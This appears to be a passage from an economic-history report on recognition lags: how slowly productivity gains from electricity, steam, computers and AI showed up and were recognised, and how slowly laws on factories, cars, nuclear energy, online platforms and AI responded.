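People now often apply this history to AI, but the dates it gives vary widely with the starting point. In *The AI Moment?*, Daly (2026), president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly 100 years from the first generation of electric current to the productivity gains of the 1920s, and dates the origins of AI to the 1940s and 1950s. Daly does not offer a date for AI's gains, but the same interval would put them in the 2030s or 2040s. Electricity took only about 40 years if one counts from Edison's lighting of 1879, the first commercial product that ordinary people could use. The same interval from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 ends in the 2060s.

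### Steam engines and the spread of technology between countries

Steam was even slower than electricity. Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British growth in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). In this method, a technology's contribution is roughly its weight in the economy multiplied by how fast it grows or improves. A small industry therefore adds little to national growth even when it is changing fast, as in Mokyr's example.

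Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker before 1830, about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850, and about 0.4 between 1850 and 1870. Its contribution therefore peaked about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Early engines burned so much coal that they were worth having mainly where coal was cheap or water power was scarce, and high-pressure engines did not become common until the mid-nineteenth century.

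Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) covers 15 technologies, including railways, telephones and computers, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average was over a century for steamships and motor ships, and under twenty years for computers and mobile phones.

Comin and Hobijn estimated when a technology first arrived in each country, which happens before it is widely used, so the adoption lag as defined here would be longer. Their data also end in the early 2000s, too early to show a 45-year lag for something invented in the 1970s, so recent technologies may seem to have spread faster than they did. But nearly every country had mobile phones by then, so most of the speed-up is probably real.

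A shorter adoption lag does not guarantee an equally quick effect on productivity. A country can import mobile phones in a year, but the factory owners David studied had to rebuild their factories. Comin and Hobijn's results do not show that firms have become faster at reorganising.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm also makes productivity look lower than it is during the change, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of the economy's output. But if the firm's own staff spend a year redesigning how the firm operates, statisticians count their hours and mostly miss what they produce, because nobody sells it.

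Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them instead redesign the firm around new software, and the redesign is worth as much as the goods they would have made.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers on the redesign | Goods made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
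| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 2, although the firm is no less productive. It then jumps by 28% in year 4, when the true rise is 15%. On a graph, the measured line dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in a J shape.

The dip in measured productivity is smaller and lasts longer for a whole economy than for a single firm, because firms reorganise at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than the official figure, after correcting for the unmeasured investment that went with computer hardware and software.

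The J-curve is a good explanation of why productivity can look weak early in a revolution. However, weak productivity is not evidence that a revolution is coming, because a technology that wastes people's time also lowers productivity. If the redesign in the example had failed, the firm would have gone back to making 100 units in year 4, and its accounts for years 2 and 3 would have looked the same.

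### Why forecasters change their minds slowly

Even if the gains arrive and statisticians measure them correctly, economists would still take years to be sure, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, notes that American productivity growth over a year has ranged from −2% to 7%, while the long-run average is just over 2%. The important shifts in the trend have been about one and a half percentage points, up or down, so one excellent year isn't enough to show that a boom has begun.

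Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, worked out how fast a sensible forecaster should react. They assumed that growth in any year is a trend plus temporary noise, and that the trend itself drifts a little each year. Under these assumptions, and with enough past data, the best estimate of the trend follows a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (latest growth − old estimate)

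The number λ, called the gain, is the share of each surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting. It depends on φ, the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the noise:

λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Edge and colleagues used a λ of 0.115 a year, based on earlier estimates from American data. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the trend typically moves only about an eighth as much in a year as the noise does.

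Now suppose the trend jumps from 1.5% to 2.5% and growth is then exactly 2.5% every year. In the first year the forecaster sees a surprise of one percentage point and raises the estimate by 0.115 points. Each later surprise is 88.5% as large as the one before, so after *n* years the estimate has risen by a fraction 1 − 0.885ⁿ of the shift.

| Years of faster growth | Estimated trend | Share of the shift registered |
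| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.62% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.81% | 31% |
| 5 | 1.96% | 46% |
| 10 | 2.21% | 71% |
| 19 | 2.40% | 90% |

The estimate takes nearly six years to reflect half of the change, even in data without noise. In real data, a bad year or two could easily push it back down.

A forecaster could react faster by using a larger λ. With a λ of 0.22, the estimate would register half of the shift in less than three years. But a single unusual year of growth three points above the trend would then raise the estimate by two-thirds of a point, and the forecaster would keep announcing booms that did not exist. The same trade-off arose with the diplomatic cables, where catching more of the important cases meant accepting more false alarms.

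The right value of λ is very uncertain. One study that Edge and colleagues cite found a 90% confidence interval that included zero. If λ were zero, the trend would never change and forecasters should ignore all surprises.

### Official forecasts from 1995 to 2001

Economists now generally date the start of the American productivity boom of the 1990s to the middle of the decade. Edge and colleagues compared the long-run forecasts that three bodies published at the time with those the rule would have produced from the data then available. All the figures are from January or February of each year.

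| Year | Congressional Budget Office | Council of Economic Advisers | Survey of Professional Forecasters | Updating rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

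The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, raised its forecast by 0.1 points in the first four years and then by 0.7 points in a single year. The professional forecasters became slightly more pessimistic as the boom was starting. The recognition lag for this boom was about five years, counting from 1995.

The rule uses only past productivity, yet it follows the forecasts fairly closely. This suggests that the forecasters were behaving reasonably. They did not literally use the rule, and they presumably also read about the internet, but their estimates moved about as much as the productivity data justified.

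Economists were also slow to recognise the opposite change in the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed sharply. The Council's estimate of the trend was 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and it did not fall to 1.5% until 1979. Simple prejudice against new technology therefore cannot explain the delay, since economists were just as slow to accept bad news.

Williams, now president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this the "recognition problem". He says the rule has continued to track professional forecasts in the two decades since he and his colleagues developed it, including after the slowdown of the mid-2000s. He is judging his own work, but the test is fairly demanding because it uses data that did not exist when the rule was written.

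### When the past changes

Forecasters in the 1990s also had wrong data. In January 1997, the official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%. A year later it was 1.3%, and by January 1999 it was 2.5%. So a forecaster who looked carefully at the data in early 1997 would have concluded that growth was slowing.

Part of the correction came from a change in method. According to The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), American statisticians began in 1999 to count spending on software as investment. This fixed some of the mismeasurement behind the J-curve, since firms had been building up a valuable asset that the accounts left out. The effect on the earlier 1990s was large:

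| Date of the data | Average productivity growth, 1989–95 |
| --- | --- |
| September 1996 | 0.89% |
| February 2000 | 1.40% |
| June 2026 | 1.51% |

Better data would not have made the forecasters much quicker, though. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the revised figures available in 2004, the estimated trend started higher, at 1.7% in 1995, but still reached only 2.0% by 2001. The actual forecasts jumped in 2000 partly because the revisions brought several years of good news at once.

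Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer record. They found that data revisions add to the uncertainty, often several years after the first release, but that the largest changes in economists' view of a past trend come from observing later growth.

These revisions can continue for decades. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated trend growth in total factor productivity for 1999 at 1.3%, but after revisions published in 2021 its estimate was at least 2.6%. Its estimate for 2008 fell from 1.2% to below zero.

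Danto's argument applies here. Whether 1996 was part of a boom depended partly on growth in 1997 and 1998, so nobody could have known in 1996, even with perfect statistics. But people could still estimate the odds, using other evidence as well as the productivity figures.

### The Federal Reserve in 1996

The best-known attempt to improve on the official statistics was at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In the summer of 1996 the economy was growing strongly and unemployment was falling from about 5.5%. The Fed's staff thought inflation would tend to rise if unemployment fell below a level somewhere between 5.5% and 6%. By the second half of the year, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026), a "substantial minority" of the committee that sets interest rates wanted to raise them.

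The productivity figures available at the time supported the case for raising interest rates. If pay rises by 4% and output per hour by 1%, the labour cost of each unit rises by about 3%, and firms have to raise their prices or accept lower profits. According to the St. Louis Fed, the first estimates showed annual productivity growth falling from 3.4% to 0.4% between the third quarters of 1995 and 1996. The revised figures show it rising from 1.6% to 2.5%.

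The Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, did not believe the official numbers. Wages were rising but inflation was not, which was hard to explain if productivity was stagnant. Companies were also investing heavily in computers and describing large savings. Daly, who began her career at the San Francisco Fed in that period, lists some of the examples Greenspan relied on:

- wholesalers and retailers that used software to hold less stock
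- trucking companies that used satellite positioning to avoid driving empty lorries
- manufacturers that used computer-aided design to customise products and waste less material

Her colleagues in San Francisco visited factories and found many similar cases. They also found firms asking how to redesign their whole way of working around computers, much as factory owners had eventually done with electricity.

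Stories like these are weak evidence by themselves, because executives tend to speak well of equipment they have just bought. But Greenspan also had his staff check decades of industry figures for internal consistency, as Wiseman (2026) recounts in *'90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House*. According to these figures, service businesses, from shops to law firms, had become less productive over the years despite strong competition and huge spending on technology. This was very hard to believe, and it suggested that the official figures were missing output.

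In September 1996 Greenspan persuaded the committee to leave its interest rate at 5.25%. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, while core inflation (which leaves out food and energy prices) continued to drift down. The economy grew by more than 4% in every year from 1997 to 2000.

Greenspan's policy was more cautious than people often remember. He argued against raising rates but did not cut them either, so as inflation fell, the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) rose to around 3% in 1997, about as high as at the peak of the Fed's previous round of tightening. The Fed also raised its rate by a quarter of a point in March 1997 because it worried about strong demand. It cut rates in 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund collapsed, but from mid-1999 it raised them from 4.75% to 6.5% in less than a year, partly because gains in technology shares were encouraging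 people to spend.

Greenspan recognised the productivity boom three or four years before most professional forecasters. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim about late recognition, since the information he used was available to others in 1996. But the episode deserves limited weight, since people remember it because he was right, and nobody seems to have counted the times executives told central bankers equally exciting stories and no boom followed.

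It is also uncertain whether productivity growth kept inflation down. Greenspan himself thought workers feared losing their jobs to automation and so did not press for large pay rises, which would have restrained inflation even without a productivity boom. Falling trade barriers, high immigration, and fairly stable food and energy prices may also have helped. Greenspan was right about productivity, but he may have been partly lucky that inflation stayed low.

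### The argument over AI and interest rates in 2026

Greenspan's decision became politically important again in January 2026, when President Donald Trump chose Kevin Warsh to lead the Fed. Warsh had argued that productivity gains from AI could justify lower interest rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the president wanted someone with "an open, Greenspan-like mind".

Many economists replied that this got the history wrong. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, pointed out that the Fed was deciding in 1996 whether to hold off on raising rates, and nobody was proposing to cut them because of productivity. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard complained that Warsh and Bessent talked only about what Greenspan did in 1995 and 1996 and forgot what he did in 1999 and 2000. Conditions are also less favourable now, with rising trade barriers and much larger government deficits.

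There is also disagreement about whether a productivity boom calls for low interest rates at all. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, argued that AI would push rates up because firms will borrow to invest in it and households will save less, expecting higher wages.

Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026) reports Goolsbee's view that the right response to a productivity boom depends on whether people already expect it. In 1995 few people did, so the economy's capacity grew faster than spending and inflation stayed low. By 1999 everybody was talking about the new economy. Investors felt rich and firms invested heavily, so spending rose before the productivity gains arrived. Goolsbee called this "counting the chickens" and thought the Fed should respond with higher rates.

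Williams's simulations offer some support for this. In the New York Fed's model of the economy, a lasting rise in productivity growth pushes inflation down for a sustained period if firms and households are slow to recognise it. If they recognise it at once, inflation changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point and real interest rates rise immediately. Williams stresses that the results depend on the model, but they suggest that the happy combination of the late 1990s existed partly because most people were slow to notice the faster productivity growth.

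Expectations for AI have come early. In May 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech by the president of the St. Louis Fed, said American excitement about AI had reached "a fever pitch" and listed eight other current or recent Fed policymakers who had commented on productivity and interest rates. In 1996, Greenspan had to persuade his colleagues that there was anything to discuss. If Goolsbee is right, 2026 looks much more like 1999 than 1996.

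Events since then have mostly favoured Warsh's critics. On 19 November, Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that building data centres was already pushing inflation up, and that productivity gains might push it down only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). The Fed's rate was then between 3.75% and 4%, and observers expected another rise in December. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record because data centres were competing for chips and other components, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

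Warsh, by then chairman, still thought in November that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. But he spent more time than before on the risks, including a fall in share prices if the investments disappoint. He did not mention inflation. He could still be right about AI and productivity in the long run, because the dispute is mainly about demand and prices in the meantime.

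### AI adoption and productivity so far

Many people use AI, but most of them do not yet use it for much of their work. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, up from about 45% a year earlier. But workers used it for less than 6% of their working hours. Both figures are probably higher now.

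Firms show a similar gap. In a speech published in February, Barr cited a McKinsey survey in which most businesses that used AI were still experimenting or running pilots (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some had abandoned their trials. But there is some evidence that workers use AI without telling their managers, in which case surveys of firms underestimate adoption.

American productivity has been growing quite fast. On 5 November the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimated that it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. Five weeks later, BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 4.9%, the highest rate since 2020. The figure for growth over the whole year rose from 2.1%, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%.

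| Period | Annual productivity growth, US nonfarm business |
| --- | --- |
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

A single quarter should change a forecaster's estimate of the trend only slightly. The quarterly version of the updating rule has a λ of 0.03, so a forecaster who thought the trend was 2% would raise the estimate to about 2.1% after a quarter at 4.9%. The average since 2019 is more informative. A forecaster who started at 1.5% in late 2019 and then saw steady growth of 2.3% would by now have closed a little over half of the gap, putting the trend at about 1.95%.

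It is much harder to say how much of this improvement comes from AI. The faster growth is measured from late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, so something else must explain at least part of it. Joe Brusuelas, chief economist at the consulting firm RSM, attributed the strong figures of 2025 to automation that companies bought during and after the pandemic, when they could not find enough workers. Other economists saw the first effects of AI in the same figures and expected larger gains later.

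Differences between industries do not show which explanation is right either. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the gains came from elsewhere in the economy. That is roughly what one would expect if AI were helping mainly with office work, but it is also consistent with Brusuelas's explanation, since restaurants and warehouses were short of workers too. The St. Louis Fed reports that productivity appears to have risen in occupations where AI use has become more common, though it considers the effect on the whole economy still unclear.

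The optimistic interpretation, based on the J-curve, is that firms are making large unmeasured investments in learning to use AI, so true productivity is higher than the official figures. Martin Baily, who chaired Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, also expects a delay, because companies find change expensive and risky and have to train their staff. But failed experiments would produce much the same figures for now, as in the example of the imaginary firm.

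Daly suggests looking for firms that redesign their work, since redesign came before the gains from both electricity and computers. In February she saw little of it. Several financial firms were saving time and money by using AI to review documents and check loan applications, but they had not changed their process for making a loan. She compared this to a factory that replaces its steam engine with an electric motor but keeps the same floor layout.

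## How long laws and institutions took to respond

Governments have often been as slow to adapt to new technology as the factory owners who kept their steam-age shafts. This may be because nobody has noticed a problem, or because people have noticed it but cannot agree on a remedy or make one work. Better monitoring would help only in the first case. The best-documented example, the regulation of British factories, mostly points to the second.

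### Factory laws without inspectors

Arkwright opened his mill at Cromford in 1771, and by 1788 Britain had over 200 like it, according to Wikishire's *Derwent Valley Mills*. In 1784 a fever broke out at a cotton works in Radcliffe, near Manchester, and the magistrates asked local doctors to investigate. The doctors never found out how the fever started, but they concluded that long hours were injuring the children (Hutchins and Harrison, *A History of Factory Legislation*, 1911). The magistrates then resolved not to let parishes apprentice pauper children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. In 1796 the same group of doctors, led by Thomas Percival, called for national legislation.

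Parliament passed the first Factory Act in 1802 with little or no opposition. Its sponsor, Sir Robert Peel, was a mill owner and the father of the later prime minister. He said his own factories were grossly mismanaged and that he had no time to put them right. The Act limited apprentices to twelve hours' work a day and phased out their night work by June 1804. It also required magistrates to appoint two visitors, one of them a clergyman, to inspect the mills.

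MPs accepted this easily because they saw it as part of the poor law, which already made parishes responsible for pauper children. When one MP proposed covering all factory workers, others objected that free workers were a different matter.

The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 failed. Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts* describes how magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first and then stopped, and how owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Peel, the mill owner who had introduced the Act, was one of the few who kept registering. Steam power also reduced the Act's reach. Early mills stood beside remote streams, where labour was scarce, so their owners brought in apprentices. Steam engines let owners build in towns and hire local children who lived with their parents, and the Act's limit on hours did not apply to them.

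Parliament tried again in 1819, 1825 and 1831. The 1819 Act covered all children in cotton mills and banned work under the age of nine, but had led to only two prosecutions by 1825. Enforcement depended largely on informers, who could collect half of the fine. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so the informer had to be a worker, and a worker who gave evidence could lose his job and find no other in the district. Many adult workers also gained from child labour. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult operatives, rather than the mill owners, employed about half of the workers under eighteen.

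### The inspectors of 1833

Even a well-meaning owner found it hard to shorten the working day alone. In 1831 the doctor Charles Turner Thackrah described how the dinner hour had shrunk. One manufacturer with urgent orders asked his workers to return five minutes early. Other mills copied him, and the cut grew to ten minutes. The extra work made goods cheaper, so any owner who restored the full hour would lose money. Thackrah concluded that only a law could help.

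The campaign for a ten-hour day grew quickly after 1830. A parliamentary committee under Michael Sadler, a Tory MP, collected evidence of exhaustion and cruelty. Mill owners disliked the result and demanded a second inquiry. To general surprise, its commissioners also recommended legislation, and called the existing law "almost entirely inoperative".

The commissioners and the campaigners disagreed about enforcement. Lord Ashley, who had taken over Sadler's cause, wanted larger fines, larger rewards for informers, and prison for a third offence. Some manufacturers instead suggested officials with the power to enter factories, partly out of self-interest, since most of them wanted to force competitors down to the hours they already kept. The commissioners adopted the idea, and the Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors who could enter any working mill, question witnesses and impose penalties.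 It also banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited other young children to 48 hours a week. Hutchins and Harrison think the Act protected workers somewhat less generously than Ashley's bill but was much better administered.

Enforcement of the factory laws was still weak after 1833. UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act* notes that four inspectors had 4,000 mills to cover. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to visit all of his thousand mills. England had no general registration of births until 1837, so a child's age was often a guess. Magistrates often reduced fines so far that breaking the law was profitable.

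Two later Acts filled some of the gaps:

| Act | Main changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1844 | Six and a half hours a day for children; twelve for women; guards on dangerous machinery; assistant inspectors who could enter mills |
| 1847 | Ten hours a day for women and for everyone under eighteen in most textile mills |

Opposition came mainly from mill owners and political economists. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that owners made their whole net profit in the last hour of the working day, so a ten-hour law would ruin them. But Owen had told a committee in 1816 that he had cut the day at his mills from fourteen hours to twelve, including meals, and that his workers were making up most of the loss by wasting less time. In 1844 Sir Robert Peel's son, then prime minister, threatened to resign if the Commons voted for ten hours. After the 1847 Act, some owners worked women and children in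 broken shifts that inspectors could not check, and in 1850 a court ruled this legal. Parliament then fixed the hours between which women and young people could work, but added half an hour to their day in exchange.

The opponents' one fair complaint was that the law ignored children who worked for hand-loom weavers in damp cellars, even though these children were often worse off than children in mills. Large factories were easier to regulate because everybody could see them.

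How much of the delay came before recognition depends on what people had to recognise. Broad agreement that industry was transforming Britain came in the early 1820s, about ten years before the inspectors. But people could see that children were falling ill without believing in an industrial revolution. The doctors saw it in 1784, 13 years into the delay and 49 years before the inspectors. Parliament accepted it in 1802, 31 years into the delay and 31 years before the inspectors. I think 1784 is the better date for when people knew enough to act, and 1802 for when they broadly agreed.

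### Engels' pause

The Factory Acts limited hours but did little directly for wages. The economic historian Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the period from about 1790 to 1840, when British output per head grew while working-class wages stagnated. By the estimates he used, output per head rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages then caught up, rising by 123% in real terms between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose by 90%.

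Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and valuable, so profits took a larger share of income until investors had built up enough capital. Others give more weight to the price of food, which the Corn Laws kept high by taxing imported grain. Carl Benedikt Frey argues that the early machines mostly replaced skilled artisans, often with children, while later machines needed skilled adults.

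Some historians doubt that the pause in wage growth happened. Gregory Clark thinks the usual figures understate wages and overstate output. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf compared output with annual earnings and found that the pause largely disappeared once they allowed for a longer working year. But a labourer who earned more by working more days may have had no rise in daily pay.

If wages did stagnate, Carlyle's 1829 remark about the widening gap between rich and poor suggests that people noticed the symptoms at the time. Parliament did not repeal the Corn Laws until 1846, and its landowning members had profited from high grain prices. Here too, their interests seem to explain the delay better than ignorance does. Earlier repeal might have helped wages, but if Allen is right about capital, no law then under discussion would have ended the stagnation.

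### Cars, reactors and websites

American road safety followed a similar course to the factory laws. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908. By 1924 motor vehicles were killing nearly 20,000 Americans a year, and Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called a national conference on road safety. For the next forty years, officials and car makers concentrated on drivers and roads, and officials largely left car design to the manufacturers.

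Ignorance explains part of that delay. In the 1940s researchers began to study systematically how crashes injure people inside cars, and found that hard dashboards and rigid steering columns caused much of the harm. But by 1956 Ford was advertising padded dashboards and optional seat belts, so the industry knew of remedies ten years before the law required any. In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and General Motors hired detectives to investigate him. The scandal helped pass the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Nobody in either house of Congress voted against the original bills.

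Laws on nuclear energy came much faster. People saw the bomb's importance at once, and President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials. Officials had begun drafting a law before the bomb was dropped, and the government already owned the factories, so there was no private industry to oppose it.

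Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act quickly, in 1946, but had to rewrite it in 1954 to let private companies own reactors. The new version made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and Congress did not separate those jobs until 1974. International control came more slowly, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970.

An early law on internet platforms came before most of the industry existed. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because it moderated its message boards. This gave companies a reason not to moderate. Congress responded in February 1996, eight years before Facebook launched, with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, online services are generally not treated as the publisher of what their users post, and they are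 protected when they remove material in good faith.

The European Union adopted a more limited protection in 2000. By about 2017, after disputes over election interference and extremist videos, European governments broadly agreed that the largest platforms needed further rules. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and it became law in October 2022. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, and those that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025.

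The table uses the year when governments or legislators broadly accepted that there was a problem. Choosing that year required judgement in every row except the nuclear one.

| Case | Start | Problem accepted | Enforceable law passed | Years before acceptance | Years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British factories | 1771 | 1802 | 1833 | 31 | 31 |
| American road safety | 1908 | 1924 | 1966 | 16 | 42 |
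| Nuclear energy in the US | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 | 0 | 1 |
| Large platforms in the EU | 2004 | About 2017 | 2022 | 13 | 5 |

### The EU AI Act

The EU tried to regulate AI early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants and light ones for chatbots. It had no rules for general-purpose AI, which is hard to classify by use because the same system can write a poem or screen a job applicant.

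Specialists saw this gap before ChatGPT came out, although people often say that ChatGPT exposed it. Volpicelli (2023), for example, wrote in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that ChatGPT was sending European rule-makers back to the drawing board. But according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, the first calls to regulate general-purpose AI came in August 2021, and the Slovenian presidency of the Council soon added an article that mostly left such systems outside the law. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* also points out that member states were debating the question before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT made more politicians care about it.

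In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that placed duties on developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the states that challenged this approach that autumn (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Large technology companies also lobbied against the rules, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act requires documentation from developers of general-purpose models and places further duties on those who develop the most powerful ones, which it identifies partly by the computing power used in training.

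Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. That is true of the 2021 proposal, but the chapter on general-purpose models was largely a reaction to a product that millions of people were already using.

The Act took effect in stages, and the EU has since delayed some of them. The current timetable is in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026:

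| Date | What begins to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines for their developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
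| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delays come from an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first of the postponed rules would have applied.

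One official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the original rules demand too much and that the EU has bought time without fixing them. A failure to notice AI cannot explain this delay, because the high-risk rules were the core of the 2021 proposal. They will apply more than two years after the chapter that legislators added late.

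### Cultural lag and Collingridge's dilemma

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that material culture, such as tools and machines, usually changes before the laws and customs adapted to it, and that people suffer from the poor fit in the meantime. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Machinery had made American work much more dangerous by the late nineteenth century, but injured workers still had to sue under rules made for small workshops. Most states introduced compensation schemes only in the 1910s.

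In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, control is easy, but people don't know enough about the harm to justify it. By the time they do, the technology is so embedded in the economy that control is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

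Ogburn's theory fits American cars well and British factories fairly well. It fits nuclear energy badly, because lawyers were drafting the legislation before the technology had been used, and it does not fit Section 230, which was written before the largest platforms existed. More fundamentally, one cannot measure a cultural lag without deciding when the law ought to have changed. Someone who agreed with Senior about profits, for example, would have thought the Ten Hours Act came too early.

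Hutchins and Harrison argue that the factory system mostly adopted existing child labour practices. Children had worked long hours at home and in workshops well before there were mills, and writers such as Daniel Defoe had admired districts where five-year-olds earned their keep. Factories gathered this old practice into large buildings, where doctors and magistrates could see it. The law was therefore not simply catching up with a harm that machines had created.

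These cases fit Collingridge's claim that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. The 1802 Act protected apprentices shortly before mills stopped relying on them. Congress made one agency responsible for both regulating and promoting nuclear energy. The first draft of the AI Act had no provisions on general-purpose models.

The evidence gives less support to his claim that control is weak when it comes late. The Ten Hours Act came 76 years after Cromford, when textiles were one of Britain's most powerful industries, and it cut working hours without causing the ruin its opponents had predicted. In the 1860s Parliament extended factory law to potteries, match-making and many other trades. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.2 in 2024. The 1966 Act was not the only cause, because the rate had already been falling for decades,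 but it clearly did not come too late to require safer cars.

Late control was weaker where it would have meant undoing changes the technology had made to society. No American government of the 1960s could have reversed the spread of suburbs built around cars. Collingridge's argument is therefore more persuasive for irreversible changes than for harms that a later rule can reduce. Section 230 suggests that an early law can also become hard to change. Companies built their businesses on it, and Congress has made only narrow changes, such as a 2018 exception for sex trafficking.

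### Interests and weak administration

The dates support the argument that opposition and poor enforcement explain more of the delay than failure to notice. The longest interval in the table is the 42 years after American officials accepted that cars were killing people on a huge scale. Parliament passed four main factory Acts before it passed one with inspectors. Some of the time before a problem is accepted can also pass before there is much to notice. Facebook had few users in 2004, so European governments had little to notice for some time.

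The nuclear case is also consistent with this argument. Congress acted within a year, when there was no established industry to fight the law and the government had the staff and facilities it needed. But the bomb was also impossible to overlook, so it is unclear which of these factors mattered most.

European platforms are the main exception, with acceptance taking 13 years and the legal response another five. The first interval would be shorter if it started later than Facebook's launch, or if acceptance were dated from the earlier critics. Four cases with such adjustable dates can't establish a general rule, and they leave out technologies whose harms nobody recognised in time to pass a law.

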